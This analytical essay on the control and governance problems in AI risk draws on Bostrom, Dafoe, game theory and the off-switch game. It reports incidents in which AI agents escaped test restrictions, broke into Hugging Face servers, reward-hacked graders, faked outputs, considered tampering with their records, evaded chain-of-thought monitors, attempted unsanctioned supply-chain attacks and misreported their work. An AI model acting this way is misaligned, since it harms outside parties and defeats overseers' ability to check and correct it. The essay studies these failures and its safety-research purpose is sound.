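# The control problem and the governance problem as two framings of AI risk

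## The two problems and how they came to be separated

Writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The governance problem is how developers and states can coordinate on AI, and how to get those who have it to use it for the common good. The division took its present shape between 2014 and 2020, mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the institute, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe led its programme on AI governance. Bostrom and Dafoe divided the two problems differently, and Bostrom changed his division from one work to the next.

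Suppose a company has built a system that can do most of its engineers' work, but the controls on it will take another six months to finish. The company takes the six months and does everything anyone knows how to do, and the system still pursues something its designers never intended. The failure happened because people did not know enough about building such a system, not because anyone was greedy or hasty.

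An AI system can also cause harm when the controls work and it obeys, and making it more obedient would not prevent this. Its owner might order it to break into a neighbouring country's power grid. Or an owner who means no harm might sell the system before building any safeguard against criminal customers, because a rival is close behind, and the system would then obey those criminals as it obeys everyone else.

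In a mixed case, which is harder to classify, the rival is three months behind, and the company skips the control work to stay ahead and releases a system it cannot restrain. The system's disobedience looks like a control failure, but the company could have prevented it and chose not to. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, used a similar example, with the same six months, and classified it under the control problem. Under Dafoe's later division, it is a governance problem because it is a failure to manage competition.

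### Some terms

Alignment is the match between what a system tries to do and a stated target, so its meaning depends on the target. The economist Anton Korinek distinguishes direct alignment, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also considers the system's effects on other people. A system that attacks the power grid on its owner's orders has perfect direct alignment but terrible social alignment. Direct alignment is largely a matter of robust engineering. Social alignment involves conflicts between what one person wants and what is good for a group, which Korinek looks to governance to mediate.

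A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work. Most of the founding texts are about such systems, which did not exist when the texts were written. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) explicitly assumes that superintelligence will arrive this century and does not try to prove it. Superintelligence matters to the argument because it could lead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. People can repair a mistake in ordinary software, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might prevent the repair.

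A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its lead is how far ahead it is of the next developer, measured in time. In a race, each developer benefits from being first and can move faster by taking less care.

### Two games that rivals can be playing

Economists describe such situations with small games, two of which recur throughout the literature on AI rivalry. Both rely on the idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may still be bad for everyone.

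In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The same game can model two AI developers, A and B, who each choose between taking care and hurrying. The payoffs below are invented; higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

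| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by hurrying. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both took care. This is the game's only equilibrium. A mutual promise to take care does not change it, because each would break the promise even if certain that the other would keep it.

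The stag hunt, or trust game, comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. It differs from the first game only in that hurrying alone brings 2 instead of 4.

| Stag hunt | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A hurries | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are now two equilibria, one in which both A and B take care and one in which both hurry, because each does best by matching the other. If A thinks B will take care with probability *p*, then taking care is worth 3*p* to A on average and hurrying is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A takes care when *p* is above one half.

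The same calculation works for any prize *T* for hurrying alone. If *T* is below 3, A takes care when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *T*). A needs to be about 67% sure that B will take care when *T* is 2.5, and about 91% sure when *T* is 2.9. If *T* is above 3, A does better by hurrying however much it trusts B, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Good evidence that the other side is taking care may be enough for rivals in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for hurrying.

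People disagree about which game AI developers are in. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered a worst case in which all teams are equally capable and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. In equilibrium, every team spends nothing on safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on that part of the book, grants that each team gains by neglecting safety while endangering everyone, but points out that the winner is endangered too. A team that spends nothing on safety may win a prize that is worth nothing, and it would often prefer a smaller chance of a better one. This lowers *T*. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments the post includes, would lower it further because customers may reward careful firms and because, in some kinds of AI, safety and capability may improve together. The game therefore depends partly on the technology and the market, and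 developers can also be wrong about which game they are in.

### Bostrom's two principal–agent problems

Bostrom's book made the control problem widely known under that name. He based it on the principal–agent problem from economics, which arises whenever one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act for it. The trouble comes from their diverging interests and unequal information. A commentary on the site of IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies, gives the example of a buyer with no time who hires someone to view houses and negotiate the price. The agent wants the fee and will never live in the house, and only he knows how many houses he visited.

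A project to build a superintelligence contains two principal-agent relations. In the first, a sponsor hires scientists and programmers, who may not act in the sponsor's interest. Bostrom regards this as a familiar problem with familiar remedies, such as background checks on key staff, good version control for the software, and several independent monitors. In the second, the project is the principal and the superintelligent system is the agent. He thinks the old remedies fail in this case. An employer can judge an employee by past conduct, and engineers can try most technologies on a small scale before releasing them widely. But a system capable of strategic planning could behave well because it is being observed, so a good record would prove little. The solution also has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, and it has to work in the first such system.

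Bostrom is slightly inconsistent in how he uses the term "control problem". He first divides "this control problem" into both parts, but a page later, in his summary box, he uses the name for the second part alone. The narrow use became standard, and the IEET commentary already follows it. The wide use is still worth remembering because Bostrom allows the sponsor to be anything from a single individual to humanity as a whole. If the sponsor is humanity, getting the engineers to serve it means getting the people who build AI to act for everyone's benefit, which is close to what later writers call governance.

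Neither relation covers the sponsor's own aims. A dictator with loyal engineers and an obedient system has solved both principal–agent problems.

Early in the book, Bostrom says that a project on a tight budget or in a close race may leave out checks on its staff because they cost money and slow the work. He returns to rivalry in a section of chapter 14 called "Collaboration", where he says that a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another. Even a mistaken fear can create this dynamic, as when the Allies hurried their atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one.

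He considers that racing states might attack each other, but he attributes most of the expected harm from competition to what he calls the "downgrade of precaution". Three of the first five benefits he expects from collaboration would help with the control problem (less haste, more investment in safety, and more sharing of ideas about control). The other two are avoiding violent conflict and distributing the gains more equally. He also remarks that if the control problem goes unsolved, it may hardly matter how much people collaborate afterwards.

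The section also begins to describe a second problem, though Bostrom does not yet name it. He argues that everyone should share in the benefits of superintelligence, partly on grounds of fairness, since everyone will have borne the risk, including people who never agreed to it. He proposes a "common good principle", by which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also suggests that firms adopt a clause promising to share profits above some very high threshold.

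### The political problem

Bostrom named the political problem in his 2016 paper on openness, which examines what happens if AI developers publish their code and science freely. He judges the long-term effects of openness by how it bears on two problems he calls paramount. The control problem is how to build AI systems that "do what their designers intend". The political problem, which includes the case of a dictator with an obedient AI system, is how to reach a situation in which the people and institutions empowered by AI use it to promote the common good.

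"Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" separates the control problem from the political problem because a single policy can help with one and worsen the other. Bostrom argues there that openness tightens the race between AI developers. In a tight race, a developer can no longer pause to finish its controls, or use controls that make its system slower or weaker, without falling behind. He counts both constraints as worsening the control problem. A tight race also makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, which he finds attractive and counts under the political problem.

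Bostrom therefore treats rivalry as a cause rather than a separate problem, and places its effects under whichever problem they bear on. He worries most about how rivalry before the arrival of advanced AI could affect control. Rivalry after that point falls under the political problem, since one of the consequences he lists there is a lower probability of a "singleton", a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. He fears that without a singleton, independent powers might be unable to keep a cheap and devastating weapon out of use. His political problem thus includes coordination but mostly leaves out the race to build the system in the first place.

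In January 2017 Bostrom spoke at a conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, the slides for the talk, replaces "political" with "governance" and sets out three tasks: solving intelligence, scalable control (control that keeps working as systems become more capable) and the AI governance problem. Bostrom lists eleven research agendas for the technical side, but the slide headed "the AI governance problem" contains only three dots besides its heading. He is more definite at the end, where he advises leading groups to coordinate or pool their research, to be able to withhold scientific results until it is safe to share them, and to commit themselves credibly to sharing benefits and influence. Most of this is cooperation between developers, which would make control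 easier as well as spread the gains.

That month Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, named "the coordination problem" as something to focus on now, and Dafoe later put the remark on his own slides. Hassabis was worried about a race to the finish in which people cut corners on safety, and he expected this to be hardest to prevent among national governments. The phrase is useful for the part of the governance problem that concerns rivals who would all gain from restraint but may each gain from breaking it. We can then reserve "political problem" for Bostrom's meaning, the use of power by those whom AI empowers.

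### Dafoe's line

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda for a field that barely existed, defined the AI governance problem as the task of finding the worldwide norms, policies and institutions most likely to secure "the beneficial development and use of advanced AI". Including development makes this problem broader than Bostrom's political problem, which begins when someone already holds the system. It also covers the conditions under which people build the system, such as whether they have the time, incentives and organisation to do it well.

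Dafoe's categories are kinds of work, whereas Bostrom's two problems are outcomes to secure, an obedient system and a well-used one. AI safety deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, and AI governance with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Dafoe notes that the two categories can cover everything beneficial AI requires without overlapping. Under this division, even a person's misuse of an obedient system can be partly a safety matter, because technical work may reduce the harm. A race is always a governance matter, whatever it damages. The agenda places race dynamics, and ways of avoiding or ending a race, among the questions of international security.

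The mixed case from the beginning therefore splits into safety work, which is finding out what to do with the six months, and governance work, which is making sure the company is in a position to take them. This division seems to me more convenient for assigning tasks, though less useful for explaining what has gone wrong when a system fails.

The governance framing also treats misaligned AI as one danger among several. Dafoe's agenda lists four sources of catastrophe: a superhuman system whose aims do not match human values, lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, and the slow loss of things people value but would have to give up to stay competitive. He adds that racing to develop AI makes the first much more likely. He thinks the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four, and that without them it might take a technical miracle.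 This is a strong claim, because engineers who are given time and money by an institution may still not find a method that works.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn drafted their policy paper during the same years, with a first version in 2016, and it falls between the two schemes. The paper has separate headings for destruction by AI and catastrophic failures of global coordination, with the technology race under coordination, and it covers sharing the gains under another heading, allocation. This gives rivalry a place of its own, but the paper describes the same damage from a race as Bostrom's earlier work: less safety research, less willingness to accept delay, and less room for controls that reduce performance.

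By 2020 Dafoe had divided the governance side as well. He put "managing AI competition" alongside the safety problem. This is the problem of developers who cut corners because they believe they are in a winner-takes-all race. The next problem, which he called "constitution design", is how the successful developer should set up control over a superintelligence and share what it produces. It covers much the same ground as Bostrom's political problem. Dafoe was describing a world with one or a few superintelligent systems, but he also thought it important to prepare for worlds with many ordinary systems, where incentives and interactions can cause harm with no single actor at fault.

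| Author and year | Names used | On the side of control or safety | On the side of governance or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Control problem; no name for the other side | A system that serves its project; in the wide sense, also engineers who serve their sponsor | Collaboration and shared gains, discussed without a common name |
| Bostrom, 2016 | Control problem; political problem | A system that does what its designers intend; a race counts here when it prevents pauses and costly controls | How the holders of AI use their power; who monopolises it; whether a singleton forms |
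| Bostrom, 2017 | Scalable control; AI governance problem | Eleven technical research agendas | Not defined |
| Dafoe, 2018 | AI safety; AI governance | Technical work on how to build AI | Norms, policies and institutions for building and using AI, including races |
| Bostrom and colleagues, 2020 | AI risk; global coordination failure; allocation | Destruction by AI | Races, under coordination; sharing, under allocation |
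| Dafoe, 2020 | AI safety; managing AI competition; constitution design | Safe systems that match human values | Rivalry between developers; then control over a superintelligence and its gains |

After separating the problems, Dafoe claimed that the two kinds of work are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. In economics, two goods are substitutes if having more of one reduces the need for the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if each is worth more when the other is available, as with left and right shoes.

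Managing competition and making AI safe are substitutes insofar as progress on either reduces how much the other has to achieve. Developers who are not racing can use slow and expensive safety methods, and a race would do less damage if safe methods were quick and cheap. The two are complements insofar as work on one makes work on the other more useful. For example, Dafoe suggests that a better understanding of the strategic risks from competition could help safety researchers decide what to concentrate on, and that technical means of verifying whether parties keep an agreement could help states and companies coordinate.

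If the control and governance problems were purely substitutes, it would make sense to put most of the effort into whichever is easier to solve, but if they were purely complements, neglecting one would waste much of the work done on the other. Dafoe recommended pursuing all the promising lines of work at once and keeping the two fields in conversation, but he did not estimate whether the problems are more substitutes or complements.

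## The control problem: making a system do what its developers intend

To make a system do what they intend, developers must state a goal, train the system to pursue it, check that it learned that goal and not another, and keep the ability to correct or stop it. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed much of the argument that each step is hard and gets harder as systems become more capable. They did so years before anyone could test the argument on a real system. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into another company's servers during a test. This section begins with that incident because it bears on all four steps.

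### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. The test gives an agent (a model that works through many steps on a computer) software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without being told to, got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board, and used it to plan an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

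Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

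Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce any flag without doing the task. But they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

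The researchers analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the unreleased model that did most of the damage. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that.

### Stating the goal

Russell imagined a system that we tell to minimise human suffering. Because humans always find some way to suffer, the system's best move is to end the human race. In Bostrom's version, a system with the goal of making paper clips turns everything within reach into them, including people. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) retell both stories in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* and concede that such stories are cartoons. The stories still illustrate how hard it is to foresee what a literal goal permits.

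Greater capability makes the control problem worse because any goal that a machine can score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose an examiner marks answers out of 10 and marks every honest answer correctly, but also gives 10 to one worthless trick answer. A weak system finds an honest answer worth 6, a stronger one finds an honest answer worth 9, and the strongest finds the trick answer and scores 10. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that showed a similar pattern, in which performance on a more trustworthy measure first rose and then fell as they optimised harder against a proxy.

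The Hugging Face agents don't fit Russell's account very well. Russell worried that a machine might be unable to tell that an instruction was not to be taken literally, but METR found that these agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway. Großmann quotes one whose reasoning ran "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This is less of a problem for Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require the system to misunderstand anyone. For everyday tasks, getting a model to act on what its developer means may now be harder than getting it to understand what they mean.

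### Training the goal in

Developers shape a modern model's goals through training rather than writing them in directly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can fail in two ways. In reward hacking, the model learns to satisfy the grader without doing the job. In goal misgeneralisation, the model does the job during training, but has learned a goal that leads to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if the coin in a training maze is always at the right-hand end, a system that seems to have learned to fetch coins may only have learned to go right.

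After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found both, more or less. One training task, described in the technical report OpenAI published with its summary, required an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and got the reward. Another agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator powers to change it, and the grader rewarded it too. Such behaviour became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

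The message board looks more like misgeneralisation. OpenAI trains its models to share out work through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to situations where they lacked the tool. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during one training run, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The combination may well have been rare, but its individual elements were not. OpenAI admits that it cannot ensure every training task is solvable, and its own review found that training had been rewarding agents for going out of bounds. Although the scale of the attack was unusual, training had been strengthening the tendency behind it for a while.

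A weak agent given an impossible task fails, but a strong one has other options, and it has more of them the longer it keeps trying. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. But customers pay for persistence, so it is awkward to train away. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, about a month before its planned release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission in internal tests and had sometimes misreported what it had done, both more often than its predecessor. It was also less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI as having to choose between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. Neither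 account gives a failure rate, so it is hard to say how bad the problem was.

### Checking what the system learned

Bostrom worried that a system capable of planning might behave well during testing because someone was watching. The July agents tried to deceive the automated scorer that checked their work. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained output that an agent had faked, always on a small scale. METR saw no case in which an agent reasoned about fooling a human, and the agents set out their plans openly in their chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. This is far from the patient strategy Bostrom described, but it is still deception of an overseer, and nobody set out to train it.

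Different tests of the same model can give conflicting results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the same month that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. Mint identified the earlier models as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

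OpenAI, however, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, describes a simulation that produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Even in that simulation, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. A model can behave better than its predecessor at most work and worse in a hacking exercise, so calling it "more aligned than the last one" is not very informative without specifying the situation.

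Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600, a rate that would produce about 630 flags in a million such tasks. If a later model completed 50,000 tasks without a serious failure, testers could be 95% confident, by a standard rule of thumb, that its true rate of serious failure was below 3 in 50,000, or about one in 17,000. That holds only if the tasks people give the model later resemble the test tasks, which is in doubt when a system becomes able to do new things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Models may also recognise tests. Großmann cites an experiment in which models that had trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on the benchmarks.

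Bad results generalize just as poorly. AISI's finding comes from simulations, which do not show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their chain of thought, but mostly in tests that instructed them to, which gives little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted. None of these tests can show whether a much more capable successor will have the same faults.

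Großmann argues that nobody can solve alignment, partly because of proofs that no general procedure can certify the behaviour of every sufficiently complex program. As he acknowledges, these are worst-case results, and engineers may still be able to check a particular system for a particular use.

### Correcting or stopping it

If the first three steps go wrong, people can still fix the system or switch it off, unless it resists. Bostrom argued that it might, because almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged, become more intelligent and acquire resources, each of which makes success more likely. He calls these instrumental goals. A system built to make paper clips could resist a shutdown without having any will to live, if it worked out that it cannot make paper clips while it is off. A more capable system is more likely to work this out and better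 able to act on it.

Russell agreed about the danger but thought it could be avoided. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Druzin and colleagues cite only for the danger, he and three co-authors (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel) study a machine that is designed to satisfy its owner's preferences but is uncertain what they are. In a simplified version with invented payoffs, the machine can take an action that is worth +10 to the owner with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. The machine can instead propose the action and let the owner decide whether to switch the machine off, which would be worth 0. An owner who always judges correctly allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones, so deferring to her is worth 10*p*. When *p* is 0.6, deferring is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 2, so the machine's uncertainty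 gives it a reason not to disable its off switch.

But owners make mistakes. If the owner misjudges the action with probability *e*, deferring is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10(*p* − *e*). This beats acting at once only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the machine's own chance of being wrong. The machine therefore has reason to defer only as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 95% sure would overrule an owner who errs one time in ten. Russell's remedy weakens as the machine's judgment becomes more accurate than that of the people supervising it. The remedy also assumes that the machine is trying to serve its owner, which is not true of a machine that has learned to please a grader.

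The July incident gives Bostrom's list some support. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is close to what he meant by acquiring resources. The incident gives less support to his claim about self-preservation. METR found agents volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, and some crashed their own runs to get information for the others. Bostrom could reply that an agent working for a shared aim doesn't need to survive itself. That is a fair reply, but it makes his argument less useful for predicting what any one agent will do.

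The failures at this step in July were mostly human. An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI shut them out and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. OpenAI noticed this on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the runs.

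OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitors it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing about the incident. Better evidence comes from a second case on 20 September, when a different model got past its internet restrictions during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That is far better than eleven days, but OpenAI's August plan expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert was one of those, the responders took several times longer than the plan allows.

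### Alignment without control, and control without alignment

Druzin and colleagues treat alignment and control as two problems, though both belong to the control problem in Bostrom's sense. They define alignment as whether a system acts in line with the goals people intended, and control as whether people can still direct or stop it. A system can have both, either one, or neither, which gives four cases. The ranks in this table are theirs.

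| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | Best: the system promotes human flourishing and people can direct it | Third: the system sometimes acts against human interests, but people can correct it |
| People lose control | Second, "arguably": nobody can direct the system, but it improves human welfare | Worst: the system acts against human interests and nobody can stop it |

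The table's top and bottom ranks are hard to dispute, but the middle two are less certain because the table compares outcomes as if people knew which one they were in. Suppose the best case is worth 1, the worst 0, an aligned system beyond control 0.8, and a misaligned one under control 0.6, which matches the table's ranking. If people lose control of a system that is aligned with probability *p*, the expected value is 0.8*p*. That is better than a certain 0.6 only if *p* is above 0.75, and given how little the tests can establish, it is not obvious that anyone could justify that much confidence in a system much more capable than its testers. Control may also fail. If control over the misaligned system has only an even chance of holding, its expected value falls to 0.3, and *p* needs only to exceed 0.375. The ranking therefore depends on whether people can be surer of alignment or of control.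 With present systems that is probably control, since engineers can test a system's off switch more easily than they can inspect its aims, but I would not count on this for a superintelligence.

The middle cases also differ in what can happen next. People who control a misaligned system can work on it and perhaps move it into the best case. People who have lost control of an aligned system can't change what it is aligned to, even if they find a mistake or change their minds. But a misaligned system has Bostrom's instrumental reasons to escape, so the third-ranked case may not last as capability grows. That case is ranked as "not catastrophic" because people can step in, which is true only if they step in soon enough. OpenAI regained control in July, but only after agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines.

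The second-ranked case is also ambiguous. Developers normally intend to remain able to correct their system, so a system that prevents this is not aligned with their intentions. It could still be aligned with human welfare, and the table implicitly switches to that standard. If alignment means following developers' intentions, the second-ranked case covers almost nothing except situations where people give up control on purpose.

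### One event, two descriptions

AISI had its own incident in July 2026 while testing models on simulated computer networks. In 19 instances across 122 attempts, the agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 instances and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates the number of separate failures. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

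One could say that the systems exceeded their instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had also told the agents to act as hackers, turned off their cybersecurity filters and given them a live internet connection, so one could equally say that an organisation ran a test badly. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first calls for better training and the second for a better-isolated test.

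Großmann offers a way to choose between them. He argues that people should judge alignment against a target fixed beforehand, because otherwise they can call any bad result "unintended" after the fact. By that standard the Hugging Face attack was a failure of the system, since the agents themselves reasoned that it was outside their task. The AISI case is less clear because it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. In an exercise full of simulated targets, it might have mistaken a stranger on the internet for another one.

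The test setup mattered even in the clearer case. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. If the same trained model's behavior can change this much with what its developer puts around it, then whether it "does what its developers intend" depends partly on the developer. OpenAI seems to accept this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

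Some of the bad practice is also hard to avoid. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to remove the safeguards that would hide its capabilities, which means running the model in its most dangerous form.

### One developer, one intention, enough time

The four steps assume that a developer can finish each one before starting the next. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, before the people leading the response knew that the message board mattered. It later paused some of its training and held back a finished model, but a developer with a rival close behind might do neither.

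They also assume that the developer knows what it wants. OpenAI wanted its agents to keep going when a task was hard and to stop when it was impossible, but an agent in the middle of a task often cannot tell which it is facing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of GPT-6.1 Astra that there is a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Better engineering can ease the trade-off, but someone still has to decide how much persistence to give up for how much restraint.

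Finally, the definition of the control problem mentions only the developer's intentions. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should run hacking tests with the safeguards off, or in how long an agent should keep trying before giving up.

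## The governance problem that remains when systems obey

If engineers solved the control problem, every AI system would do what its operator intends, whether that operator is a company, a ministry or a customer with an account. Agents would no longer escape their test environments or fool their graders. But people could still use these systems to hurt each other, or cause damage with them that none of them wanted.

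Analysts have often divided AI risks into misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out too much, because technology can also put people in a position where sensible, well-meaning decisions lead to disaster. They proposed a "structural perspective" for studying such cases. Perfect obedience would remove most accidents, but it would do little about structural risk and could make some kinds of misuse easier.

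### Misuse, from one customer to a coup

The simplest misuse takes one malicious person, who might forge a video or automate a phishing campaign. The harm depends on how much the system adds to what that person could already do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) reviews the evidence on biological weapons. Two studies from 2024 compared groups planning an attack with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Those models are long out of date, and by 2025 developers were reporting that newer ones gave some useful help. A weapon also takes laboratory skill and equipment, which a chatbot can't provide. But the paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work and may also control robots. Such a system would make the need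 for skill and equipment much less of an obstacle.

Developers can train a system to refuse criminal requests, but much of the help criminals need is with legal tasks. Großmann imagines a small hacking group whose next target runs on unfamiliar software. An AI system explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts some code, all of which honest engineers ask for every day. With that help, the group can carry out an attack it would otherwise have abandoned. He cites a game-theoretic model by Mattsson and colleagues in which any advice that fully helps honest users also helps malicious ones if the system can't tell them apart. Someone then has to decide how much help honest users should give up, or how much they should have to reveal about themselves to get it.

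The largest form of misuse is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes a country and uses AI for work that would otherwise take thousands of willing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. Those people can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government, but an obedient machine does neither.

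As an invented example, suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82%. The true figures would differ because real soldiers influence each other, so refusals tend to come in clusters or not at all, but a smaller plot would still have fewer people who might stop it.

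The developers of a system are in the best position to misuse it, because they can retrain it to serve them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a government could coerce the developers, and that thieves who copied the system's weights (the numbers that training produces) would have much the same power. Such theft is plausible, since security services and large technology companies have suffered serious breaches.

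A plotter also has to be sure that the AI systems will obey. Replacing soldiers with these systems removes the people who could have restrained them, so if the systems turn out to be misaligned, a human coup could turn into a loss of control.

### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making an AI system less likely to take over could make it more likely that a person takes over with its help. A dictator would have little use for a system that nobody can direct, because long plans need a system that reliably follows its operator. Alignment techniques help make systems reliable, and some of the people who use the techniques or the resulting systems will have terrible aims.

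Reliability matters more for some crimes than for others. Suppose a system carries out each instruction correctly nine times in ten, and a single mistake ruins the plan. It will complete a 50-step plan about once in 200 attempts. At 99% reliability, it will succeed about 60% of the time. For a one-step crime, the same improvement only raises the success rate from 90% to 99%. A coup takes many steps, so better alignment would help its leaders a great deal, while someone who only wants to cause destruction may manage with a less reliable system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act.

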